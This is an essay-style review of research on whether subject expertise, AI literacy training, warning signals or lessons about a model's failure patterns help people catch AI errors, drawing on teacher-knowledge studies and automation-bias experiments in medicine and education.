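Students whose teachers knew both answers did better on questions with strong misconceptions than on questions with weak ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that these students had learned to spot the tempting answer and rule it out. A student who had learned nothing else and guessed among the other four options would be right 25% of the time instead of 20%. So part of the benefit may have been skill at avoiding a known mistake, without much more understanding of biology. A biology teacher would want more than that, but avoiding known mistakes is a large part of an overseer's job.

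The advantages were small by the paper's own standard when averaged over all the questions. The researchers couldn't assign students to teachers at random, and they didn't observe what the better-informed teachers did differently in class. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how often teachers knew students' most common wrong answer. One is 31%, which is little better than guessing, while others add up to nearly 48%.

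Teachers apparently don't learn much of this on the job. Chen and colleagues cite a large American study by Doyle and colleagues (2018), in which an extra year of teaching improved knowledge of students' misconceptions by less than 1% of a standard deviation on average. At that rate, a thirty-year career would add less than a third of a standard deviation. Almost none of the teachers' training helped either, except for learning the basic science. Krauss and colleagues report that more experienced German mathematics teachers didn't score higher on either kind of knowledge.

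This result is worrying for anyone who expects overseers to learn a model's weaknesses just by working with it. People did learn Marvin's weaknesses that way, but they lost money as soon as they accepted bad advice. Teachers may get no such immediate feedback about a particular misconception unless they look for it. A doctor who approves an AI-written report that contains an error may not find out either.

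### One kind of knowledge or two

If knowing students' mistakes is separate from knowing the subject, it should be possible to test one without testing the other. In *Unpacking Pedagogical Content Knowledge*, Hill, Ball and Schilling (2008) tried to do this for mathematics with multiple-choice questions about how students think. They reported only "partial success".

Interviews from the year before suggest why this is difficult. In *Assessing Elemental and Structural Validity*, Hill, Dean and Goffney (2007) asked 27 teachers, 18 mathematicians and 18 people in other professions, such as nursing and social work, to explain how they chose their answers to a set of questions. Six of the questions were about common student errors. One used the problem 8 + 4 = __ + 5, where the usual mistake is to write 12, because children read the equals sign as an instruction to add the numbers before it.

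Teachers drew on knowledge of students in 40.5% of their explanations for these six questions, compared with 15.5% for people in other professions and 1.8% for mathematicians. For example, one teacher had taught third and fifth grade and had seen child after child write 12. Many of the mathematicians and other non-teachers still got the right answer. About half of the mathematicians' explanations relied on mathematical reasoning, and another 31% on test-taking tricks such as eliminating options.

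This gives some support to the view that experts can work out the likely mistakes for themselves. But the mathematicians did markedly worse on these questions than on the questions about mathematics itself. Nearly all the questions were also multiple choice, which made them easier, and a lawyer reading an AI-written brief has no list of possible errors to choose from. The percentages are rough, because each group was small and the researchers had deliberately picked teachers and non-teachers with very high or very low scores on an earlier test.

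The mathematicians sometimes also saw mistakes where there were none. When students multiplied large numbers in unusual ways, some mathematicians could tell that the answer was right but couldn't work out the method. In a few extreme cases, mathematicians marked a valid approach as wrong only because it wasn't the standard one. An overseer who made the same error would be underrelying on the AI, which is a reason to include correct but unfamiliar work in any test of overseers.

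The strongest evidence that the two kinds of knowledge go together comes from Krauss and colleagues, who tested 198 German mathematics teachers. Eighty-five taught at a Gymnasium, the academic type of secondary school, and had studied mathematics to roughly master's level. The other 113 taught at other secondary schools and had studied less mathematics. To test knowledge of the subject, the researchers asked, for example, whether 0.999… equals 1, and why. To test pedagogical content knowledge (PCK), they asked teachers, for example, to draw a parallelogram whose area students might fail to find by multiplying base and height. A good answer leans so far that the height falls outside the shape.

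After the researchers corrected for measurement error, the correlation between subject knowledge and PCK was 0.79. It was 0.61 for the teachers with less mathematical training and 0.96 for the Gymnasium teachers, which is statistically indistinguishable from a perfect correlation. Gymnasium teachers had better school-leaving grades, but adjusting for this changed the correlations only to 0.60 and 0.94. They scored one standard deviation higher on PCK than the other teachers, even though their degrees included no extra training in how to teach mathematics. On the questions about students' mistakes and difficulties alone, they scored 0.85 standard deviations higher.

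Krauss and colleagues tentatively suggest that knowing the subject well helps teachers develop pedagogical content knowledge (PCK). In the same way, an overseer who knows a subject well enough might learn where errors are likely without special training. However, only 7 of the 21 PCK questions were about students' mistakes and difficulties. The others asked for several ways to solve a problem or for an explanation of a piece of mathematics, and a good mathematician would have an advantage on those.

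A high correlation also doesn't mean that people who know the subject know most of the mistakes. Suppose the share of mistakes each teacher could predict were exactly half the share of questions they could answer. A teacher who answered 80% of the questions would predict 40% of the mistakes, and one who answered 60% would predict 30%. The correlation would be perfect, but both teachers would miss most of the mistakes.

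Teachers with more mathematical training knew more about students' difficulties in the German study but were worse at predicting them in the American algebra study, probably because the two tests measured different things. Anyone who understands the area formula well can see why a leaning parallelogram might confuse students, because the difficulty comes from the geometry. But understanding the geometry isn't enough to predict whether 10% or 60% of the class will make the mistake. The algebra teachers had to know which problems students actually found harder, and the middle-school science teachers had to know which wrong answer was most common.

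Experts may therefore be able to work out which mistakes are possible but still need data to know which are common. An overseer with limited time needs that data, because nobody can check for every error a model could make.

### From students to models

Teachers and overseers have different aims. Anyone who knows what happened to the wax can mark every answer to the candle question correctly, without knowing about misconceptions. Knowing the misconception seems to help a teacher get students to give it up afterwards. Someone checking an AI's report mainly has to find the errors and doesn't have to correct the model. Unlike teachers who review grades labelled as an AI's work, the teachers in these studies weren't trying to catch errors, so their students' larger gains (0.56 instead of 0.40) don't show how many more errors an overseer would catch.

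Red-teamers are more like teachers, because developers use red-teamers' findings to change the model. A red-teamer who suspects that a model believes something false can write prompts to bring it out, much as a teacher can plan a lesson around a misconception. Annotators in RLHF also help change the model, but usually just by marking the better of two answers. That is closer to grading a test than to teaching, so they may need mastery of the subject more than a theory of why the model went wrong.

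New students also tend to make the same mistakes as earlier ones. Sadler and Sonnert trace several of the misconceptions in their 2013 test to research from the 1970s and 1980s, including the belief that a larger amount of a substance has a different boiling point. In biology, Chen and colleagues first tried out their questions on thousands of other students. On average, the most popular wrong answer made up 54% of those students' wrong answers, compared with 51% in the main study. A teacher who learned about these misconceptions early in a career could use that knowledge for decades.

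A model's mistakes can change with the next update, and some vary between attempts even without one. A student can be inconsistent too, but a teacher plans lessons for the whole class, and much of that inconsistency averages out across a class of thirty. An overseer, by contrast, usually has to judge one output at a time.

Teachers also have the advantage of being human and having once been students. The middle-school teachers who got questions wrong mostly made the same mistake as their students. Chen and colleagues also cite studies in which professional scientists fell back on common misconceptions when they had to answer quickly. A teacher can therefore guess some student errors by noticing which answers seem right at first glance. This method is less reliable for guessing a model's errors, because a model may fail at things no person finds difficult.

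Models do pick up some human errors from their training text, though. Google attributed the "basilar ganglia" error to a common mistranscription. If so, someone who had spent years correcting dictated medical reports might have been well placed to notice it. Knowing the mistakes people make should help an overseer where a model has copied them, but the overseer can only find out where that is by looking at the model's errors.

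Learning which errors are common takes more than noticing them as they come up. The education researchers knew which wrong answers were popular because they had given thousands of students the same questions and counted the results. Most of the teachers' impressions were much less accurate. Developers can do the same count for a model by running it many times on questions with known answers, but they would have to repeat it for each new version and tell overseers what had changed.

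## Experiments with planted errors

The studies of teachers measured who could name a typical mistake, not who could catch one in an AI's output. To measure who can catch mistakes, researchers need output whose errors they already know, so they either write the errors themselves or pick real AI mistakes in advance.

In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), people answered each logic puzzle alone, then saw an AI system's advice and answered again. In every batch of six puzzles, the advice was right for four and misleading for two. People overrelied on the AI if they switched from a right answer to its wrong one, and underrelied on it if they kept a wrong answer despite correct advice. The first answer lets researchers distinguish people the AI misled from those who would have been wrong anyway.

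Experiments can make overreliance look more common than it is if they don't account for the mistakes people make without advice. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people to judge whether tutors had praised students effectively, sometimes with advice from GPT-4. They counted a wrong answer as overreliance if GPT-4 had also got the question wrong. But participants working alone got about 53% of those questions wrong, so this measure would count them as overrelying on advice they hadn't seen. The questions GPT-4 got wrong were harder for people too. Working alone, participants got only about 24% of the other questions wrong.

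This gives some support to experts who think they can guess where a model will fail. On this task, an overseer who checked the difficult questions most closely would have been checking the right ones. But the evidence comes from a single task and an old model.

### Where the errors come from and how many there are

Planted errors are a poor test of whether people know how an AI tends to fail if researchers invented the errors. A doctor who has learned what ChatGPT gets wrong has no advantage when researchers wrote the mistakes in its advice, and might even look in the wrong places. Some researchers avoid this problem by using mistakes that a model actually made. Others write their own and check that they look realistic.

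Planted errors are also far more common than errors usually are in practice. Often a third or half of the advice is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial without planted errors, in which the model was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. In 12 of those, a pathologist replaced a correct diagnosis with the model's wrong one. At a 2.3% error rate, a participant would have to read about 130 cases to encounter three errors, which may be why researchers plant them.

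It is unclear which way this biases the results. People who keep running into errors may become suspicious and check more carefully than they would at work. They may also be misled more often than at work if the researchers chose especially convincing errors. The percentages below are therefore better for comparing groups within an experiment than for predicting how many errors staff at a hospital or school would miss.

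### Experts facing wrong advice

The clearest evidence that domain mastery protects people from AI errors comes from an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

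| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups did about equally well, perhaps because even a novice can score well by agreeing. On mammograms with wrong suggestions, the very experienced radiologists lost 37 points and the inexperienced ones lost 60. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

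Other medical studies report similar findings. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with doctors training in radiology, those at the higher level of training had far lower odds of making an error by following the AI (an odds ratio of 0.09). However, the simulation included only about 20 doctors, and they read descriptions of scans instead of the scans. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

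But senior doctors differ from junior ones in more than knowledge. They are used to overruling people, and might overrule an AI as readily when it is right as when it is wrong. That would lower their overreliance even if they had no skill at spotting errors.

Chen and colleagues' results look like an example of this. Their participants were 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. The AI was right 80% of the time. The table compares participants' results when they saw no AI advice with their results when they saw the AI's verdict but no explanation.

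| Share of questions participants got wrong | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, advice hidden | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| AI wrong, advice shown | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| AI right, advice hidden | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| AI right, advice shown | 20.6% | 13.4% |

Wrong advice raised the non-tutors' error rate by 22 points and the tutors' by 14. Right advice lowered the non-tutors' error rate by 9 points and the tutors' by less than 5. Tutors seem to have given the AI less weight whether it was right or wrong, which hurt their accuracy because it was usually right. When they could see the AI's verdict, they got 70% of all questions right, compared with 74% for the non-tutors, although that difference could be due to chance. Both groups would have done better by copying the AI every time.

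The tutors aren't a good proxy for people with domain mastery, because without the AI they did no better than the others at this task (70% correct, compared with 71%). Everyone had just completed the same short lesson on effective praise, which may have removed any advantage the tutors had. The tutors were also much younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39. The study does show that people with a professional background may discount an AI's advice even when that background doesn't make them better at the task.

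Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that showing professional radiologists an AI's predictions didn't improve their performance on average, because they gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent. If a shadow on an X-ray tends to fool both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right, but a radiologist who assumes independence will feel reassured by it. Knowing which images fool both would help, and radiology alone doesn't teach that.

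In the mammogram experiment, experience probably helped the very experienced radiologists tell good suggestions from bad ones, at least some of the time. If they had been rejecting suggestions indiscriminately, they should have done worse than the others when the suggestions were right, but they did slightly better.

How well experts resist bad advice can also depend on whether a citation supports it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied 46 physicians who answered medical questions alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. Physicians who had answered correctly on their own resisted wrong advice from the model 92% of the time when no citation supported it, but only 35% of the time when one did. Citations also made physicians more willing to take correct advice, raising the rate from 34% to 77%.

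The same physicians answered both kinds of question, so a general lack of medical knowledge can't explain such a large drop. They apparently used citations as a shortcut for deciding what to believe. However, the citations weren't randomly assigned, so wrong answers with a supporting citation may also be harder to recognise as wrong.

### When the right answer is on the screen

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise in their own subject, with a list that showed which of its five parts were correct. The teachers hardly needed to know the subject, because they could work out the right mark by counting the correct parts. The exercise already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A random half of the teachers read that a colleague had given this mark, and the other half read that an AI grading system had. The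 teachers then gave their own mark.

The 5 was always three points off. For some teachers it was too harsh, because four of the five parts were correct and the work deserved 8. For others it was too lenient, because only one part was correct and the work deserved 2. The researchers measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.58 points, about 14% further, if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. When the mark was too lenient, the average gap was 1.93 points with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label, which was not a significant difference.

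The teachers didn't need to know how AI systems fail, or even much about their subject, because anyone who counted four correct parts out of five could have given an 8. Their misgrading is strong evidence that mastery of the subject isn't enough to catch errors. The experiment can't show whether mastery helps, because all the participants were teachers. Most of the grading error also had little to do with AI, since teachers were off by 1.38 points even when they thought a human colleague had made the mistake.

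Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence, so a strict AI seems rigorous and a lenient one careless. Teachers who rated the grader's ability and responsibility highly tended to change the harsh mark less. But they gave these ratings after marking the work, and a teacher who has just let a mark stand has a reason to think well of the grader. The paper is also hard to follow on this point. They report in one place that teachers rated the AI's ability below a human's in both situations, and in another that the AI label was associated with higher perceived ability when the mark was harsh.

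The teachers marked only one exercise, as part of a survey, and a wrong mark had no consequences for a real student. The median teacher finished in 7.2 minutes, according to the news site Silicon Canals, which examined the paper closely. Teachers grading a real student might have counted more carefully, but they might also have been more tired, with thirty other exercises to mark.

### Whether general AI literacy helps

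If experts can miss errors that are plain to see, it might help to teach them that AI makes mistakes and how to evaluate its output. A warning is the weakest form of such teaching. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice about chest X-rays even when they had been told that the system was unreliable.

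In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested doctors with much more preparation. The 44 physicians in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of AI training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT. For a random half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice for three of the cases.

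Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given planted errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors did no harm in the three cases with sound advice, the loss in the other three was about twice as large, or 23 to 28 points. The first-choice diagnosis was right 76% of the time among physicians given errors, compared with 90.5% among the others. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the harm to those who read the wrong advice was probably greater.

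The trial shows that trained physicians can be misled, but not whether the training helped, because every physician in it had been trained. Suppose untrained physicians would also have scored 85% with sound advice, but only 60% with the planted errors. The training would then have prevented more than half of the drop in scores. If they would have scored 73% with the errors, as the trained physicians did, the training prevented none of it.

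The same team's earlier trial also had no untrained group. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians trained to use language models diagnosed cases either with a model or with conventional resources only. Those with the model scored 71.4% and the others 42.6%. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

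These figures help explain why a sensible doctor might accept bad advice. If the model is usually better than the doctor, agreeing with it works well on average, and distrusting it in general would make the doctor's work worse. A doctor can do better than always agreeing only by knowing when to disagree. According to LUMS, the university in Lahore where Qazi works, physicians outperformed the model in 31% of cases. Qazi said these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the model seemed to have missed. His description starts to identify a pattern in the model's failures, which is more useful to a doctor than a general warning that models make mistakes.

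### A short text and a two-hour workshop

Two experiments with school pupils did compare people who had been taught about AI with people who hadn't, and got different results.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school eight maths puzzles with real ChatGPT answers, half of them wrong. A random group of 19 first spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read only a general introduction.

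Pupils accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers overall. Those who had read the longer text, which covered ChatGPT's limitations, accepted 48.7% and the others accepted 55.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. But those who had read the longer text also rejected 36.8% of the correct answers, significantly more than the other group's 19.1% in statistical terms.

These figures also show how well each group told right answers from wrong ones. Pupils who read the short introduction accepted 81% of the right answers and 56% of the wrong ones, a gap of 25 points. Those who read the longer text accepted 63% and 49%, a gap of 14 points. The longer text seems to have made pupils more suspicious of answers in general, but no better at picking out the wrong ones.

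Whether such a text does more good than harm depends on how often the AI is wrong. Taking the results at face value, the text stopped pupils from accepting about 7 in every 100 wrong answers and made them reject about 18 more in every 100 right ones. If both mistakes are equally bad, the text is worthwhile only when more than 71% of the answers are wrong. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold falls to about 20%, which is far above the 2.3% error rate in the pathology trial. These thresholds are very rough because there were only 36 pupils, but they show why it isn't enough to make overseers more suspicious of an AI that is usually right.

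Rejecting a wrong answer didn't help the pupils much either. In the 69 cases where they did so, they picked the right answer from the four others 22 times (32%), when guessing would have given 25%. An overseer at this level could still be useful for flagging errors, but correcting them requires being able to do the maths.

Pupils needed no knowledge of AI to notice some of the errors. In one puzzle about weighing objects, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams, and just over half of the pupils accepted its answer. Perhaps they didn't read the working, or read it and trusted ChatGPT over their own judgment.

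Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, got better results from a longer lesson. They studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 in a French middle school, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained how language models produce text and why they can be wrong. Pupils also practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, then checked the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

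Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with the help of a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The researchers deliberately left important information out of half of these prompts, which usually led the chatbot to give a poor answer.

Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. They accepted 74.4% of the good prompts, compared with 79.2% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. When pupils did use an incomplete prompt, those from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time and the others 28% of the time. The workshop pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answer was correct, and scored modestly higher on the problems.

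The researchers couldn't assign pupils to the workshop at random, and instead assigned whole classes according to their timetables, so the groups might have differed from the start. They also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. If those pupils were less keen on school than the rest, leaving them out would make the workshop look better.

If the workshop did help, it may have succeeded where the text failed for several reasons. It lasted about thirty times as long, and pupils practised checking instead of only reading about it. They also learned something closer to a failure pattern, that a model is likely to give a poor answer when the prompt leaves something out, and the test was full of such prompts. MedGemma's reading of the rib X-ray depended on the prompt in a similar way. Even this fairly general lesson showed pupils where to look, though a lesson on one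 model's specific failures would go further.

### Feeling well informed about AI

People's assessment of how much they know about AI is an unreliable guide to how they respond to it. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier study in which clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched an AI's recommendation as those who were "extremely familiar" with it. In the Greek experiment, the AI label affected teachers who rated their technological literacy highly and had no significant effect on the others, though according to the paper the differences between such groups are uncertain. In Clerc and colleagues' study, pupils' questionnaire answers about AI didn't reliably predict how they behaved or how well they did.

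These studies examined different things, so they don't strictly contradict one another. A teacher who is at ease with computers may never have learned how AI grading goes wrong. When choosing overseers, testing them with planted errors would be more informative than asking how familiar they are with AI.

### Warning signals for individual cases

Instead of teaching overseers where the AI fails, one can tell them which cases look doubtful. Qazi and colleagues tried this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), with 72 physicians who had AI training. As before, the AI's advice contained planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a coloured traffic light with an accuracy rating. The rating was the average from three other language models.

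Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had AI training, so the signals must have added something the training hadn't provided, most likely the location of the problem, because the traffic light pointed to particular cases. But every physician in the treatment group got both the traffic light and the information about ChatGPT's general accuracy, so the trial can't separate their effects.

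A traffic light gives the overseer the benefit of knowing the AI's failure patterns without having to learn them. But it is only as reliable as the models behind it. If those models tend to make the same mistakes as the AI whose advice they rate, the light will be green for the errors that most need a human to catch them.

### Attitudes and effort

In all of these experiments, someone might let an error through for reasons other than ignorance. They might have been able to recognise it but not looked, or they might have seen it and left it because correcting it was tedious or seemed to be someone else's job. A researcher who only counts the errors that got through can't tell which reason applied.

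Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the role of effort with 2,784 participants from Prolific, who checked whether an AI had extracted the right numbers from tables in companies' greenhouse gas emissions reports. Annotators often do similar work, correcting an AI's labels instead of writing their own. Half of the participants, chosen at random, only had to flag wrong numbers, while the rest also had to type in the correct ones.

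Participants who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong numbers. The researchers assigned this extra step at random, so both groups should have known about the same amount about emissions tables and AI. A difference in knowledge can't explain why one group accepted more errors. Some participants may have noticed an error and clicked "accept" to avoid typing, and others may have stopped looking for errors once they learned that finding one meant more work.

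The researchers also varied whether people were offered a bonus for accuracy and whether the AI's first three numbers were all right or all wrong. Neither made a meaningful difference. The second result is a little surprising, since several other experiments start with correct advice to build trust. At least in this task of only ten tables, early errors didn't make people more wary. Motivation could still be an explanation even though the bonus had no meaningful effect, because people who believe they are already being careful have no reason to change what they do for a bonus.

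Beck and colleagues surveyed participants' attitudes to AI a week before the task. These attitudes were the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic characteristics such as age. Participants sceptical of AI caught more errors, and those who favoured automation accepted more of them. The sceptics were also more accurate overall, so they weren't just rejecting everything.

This part of the study is correlational, because nobody can assign attitudes at random. Scepticism may make people check more carefully. But people who have seen a lot of AI errors probably also become more sceptical. In that case, their experience would help them, and researchers who measured only attitudes would wrongly attribute the benefit to scepticism.

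The Greek teachers were unenthusiastic about AI and, on average, slightly unwilling to let it grade, but they still deferred to its harsh marks more than to a colleague's. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, quotes Megalokonomou as saying that distrust "didn't make them more vigilant". This result and that of Beck and colleagues can both be true, because Beck and colleagues compared sceptical people with favourable ones, while the grading experiment compared how similar teachers treated marks labelled as an AI's or a colleague's. A sceptical teacher might defer to a harsh AI more than to a harsh colleague, but still defer to the AI less than an enthusiastic teacher would.

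People's willingness to correct an AI may also depend on who they think is responsible for its decisions. Teachers who saw the AI grader as responsible tended to change its harsh marks less. Someone who believes that the machine, or whoever installed it, will be held responsible for the result has less reason to intervene. This fits Sterz and colleagues' account of oversight, which treats wanting to reduce the risk as a separate condition from knowing enough to do so.

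More time doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. The Estonian experiment had no time limit, and pupils who took longer over wrong answers rejected more of them, but the same was true of right answers. For people who found the puzzles difficult, thinking longer may have increased doubt without improving judgement. An expert might use the extra time better, because they can work out the answer themselves.

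Researchers can test whether people miss errors for lack of knowledge or lack of effort. After an experiment, they could show participants the outputs whose errors they had missed and ask them to find the mistake in each. Someone who finds it quickly already had the mastery to recognise it, but may have lacked either the motivation to look or the knowledge of where to look. To distinguish between those two, researchers would have to vary them independently. They could teach a random half of the participants a model's failure patterns, and give a random half of each group more time or an easier way to report errors. If untaught people with more time caught as many errors as taught people without it, an organisation could choose whichever was cheaper.

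The two remedies could also overlap, since overseers who know where to look have less to check and may be more willing to start. In the emissions task, where the AI's numbers were easy to check against a table, the simplest improvement would be to let reviewers flag an error without typing the correction.

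## Experiments that teach people where a model fails

The Estonian pupils' results suggest that general lessons about AI can make people more suspicious without making them better at spotting errors. Some researchers have instead taught people which questions or images one model tends to get wrong. These lessons don't add to people's knowledge of the subject, so any improvement most likely comes from what they learned about the model.

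People don't easily find such patterns by themselves. The workers who learned Marvin's error boundary did so by losing money in a game with only a few features to track. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) mention an earlier experiment of their own in which participants tried to describe where an AI was much better or much worse than a person. Only half did so accurately, and those who did also performed better. The researchers therefore developed a way to write the descriptions automatically and teach them to people.

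### From a list of errors to a lesson

One of their tests used an AI that looks for traffic lights in photographs taken on the road. They blurred the photographs so that people would also find the task difficult. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the errors. The researchers ran the AI on photographs with known answers. They also asked 25 people to do the task with and without the AI, and recorded when those people relied on it.
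2. Group them. Software turns each photograph into a list of numbers, so that similar photographs get similar numbers. An algorithm then searches for clusters of photographs where people would do better if they always used the AI, or always ignored it.
3. Describe each group. A language model reads captions of 15 photographs from the group and five from outside it, and writes a description. The software then looks for counterexamples, meaning photographs outside the group that match the description and photographs inside it that don't, and the language model tries again.
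4. Teach the descriptions. For each group, the learner judges one photograph with the AI's answer on the screen and finds out who was right. The learner then sees the description of the whole group, how accurate people and the AI are on it, and whether to use the AI there. Learners repeat the lessons they got wrong.
5. Test the learners on further photographs.

In one case, the language model first described a group as highways at night in various kinds of weather. The software found a busy city street at night that resembled this description but lay outside the group. After two more rounds, the description narrowed to uncongested highways at night. Examples from outside the group help correct descriptions that are true but too broad. Without them, the language model described pictures of apples as "fruit".

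The algorithm in the second step looks for places where people currently trust the AI too much or too little, rather than simply for the AI's errors. If everyone already ignores the AI on very dark photographs, teaching them that it fails there wouldn't help.

### Which patterns are worth teaching

The errors of a large language model (LLM), such as the ones behind ChatGPT, may fall into dozens of patterns, too many for people to remember. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) propose two measures for choosing which patterns to warn people about. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall within a pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones.

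Suppose a model answers 1,000 maths questions and gets 100 wrong. The table shows three patterns someone might teach. The numbers are invented.

| Pattern | Wrong answers | Right answers | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with several steps | 80 | 420 | 80% | 0.19 |
| Equations with fractions | 30 | 30 | 30% | 1.0 |
| Time differences that cross midnight | 4 | 1 | 4% | 4.0 |

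A warning about problems with several steps covers most of the model's errors, but it applies to half of all the questions, and the model gets most of those right. The warning about midnight is nearly always correct but rarely applies. The warning about equations with fractions is probably the best of the three to teach, because it covers nearly a third of the errors and is correct half the time.

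Stringham and colleagues treated a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model is wrong at least a third of the time. They add that the right threshold depends on the stakes, and that in medicine, being wrong a quarter of the time might justify a warning.

Whether a pattern is worth teaching should also depend on what people do with the warning. A pattern with a low error ratio is a poor reason to stop using a model for something, but it can still be a good reason to check there first. In the earlier example of a report with 20 claims, the five citations contained 1.4 of the two expected errors and 3.6 correct claims, for a coverage of 70% and an error ratio of 0.39. Nobody following the 0.5 rule would teach that pattern, but knowing it nearly tripled the number of errors the expert caught.

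The real models that Stringham and colleagues examined have patterns that meet the threshold. They sorted 4,900 school maths problems by the skill each one requires. For GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, five skills had an error ratio above 0.5 and together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For the newer GPT-4o, only one skill had a ratio that high, and it accounted for 11.2% of the errors. A person who had learned that one pattern perfectly would have had no warning of the other 88.8%.

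These figures depend on how the researchers sorted the problems, and sorting them differently might reveal stronger patterns. They also left out one skill on which accuracy was 0%, to avoid distorting the analysis. Unless something was wrong with those problems, a model's consistent failure at one task would be the easiest pattern to teach.

A pattern can also pass the test without being very informative. GPT-3.5 had an error ratio above 0.5 in every maths subject in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, so people would learn only not to trust the model with maths.

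### Traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested their lessons on two tasks, with participants from Prolific. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs, with about 50 people in each group. In the other, people answered MMLU questions with help from GPT-3.5, which gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation. The researchers included MMLU subjects where the model did unusually well and others where it did unusually badly, so that there was a pattern to learn.

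| Share of answers that were correct | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after the lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

People who had taken the lessons scored 5.4 points higher on the photographs than those who hadn't, a statistically significant difference. They also did slightly better than the AI alone or people alone. The lessons made no difference on the exam questions.

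Practice may explain some of the success with photographs. Another group judged example photographs and found out whether they and the AI were right, but received no descriptions. They scored 80.4%, 2.2 points below the people who got the full lessons. The standard error of that difference is about 1.9 points, so it could easily be chance. But the comparison may understate how much it helps to know failure patterns, because everyone in the study was shown some. Even people without lessons saw a card with the AI's accuracy on several kinds of photograph, such as 90% when there were more than five traffic lights and 62% when there were between one and four.

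The lessons also seem to have worked partly by making people trust the AI more. Participants without lessons pressed the button to accept its answer for 16.5% of the photographs, compared with 25.5% for those with lessons. This is a benefit, because an overseer needs to avoid underreliance as well as overreliance, but it isn't evidence that the learners caught more of the AI's mistakes.

The researchers also tested a panel that showed people, as they worked, whether the current example belonged to one of the groups and whether to use the AI for it. On the exam questions, people who saw this panel but took no lessons scored 69.8%, about 5 points below people who had neither, though this difference could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. The Pakistani physicians did better with coloured accuracy ratings for each case, so case-by-case warnings may still help, probably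 depending on how good they are.

Mozannar and colleagues give two reasons why the lessons failed on the exam questions. People were 20 points less accurate than the AI, and they could often already spot GPT-3.5's mistakes from its explanations, for example when it wrote that the question didn't contain enough information to answer.

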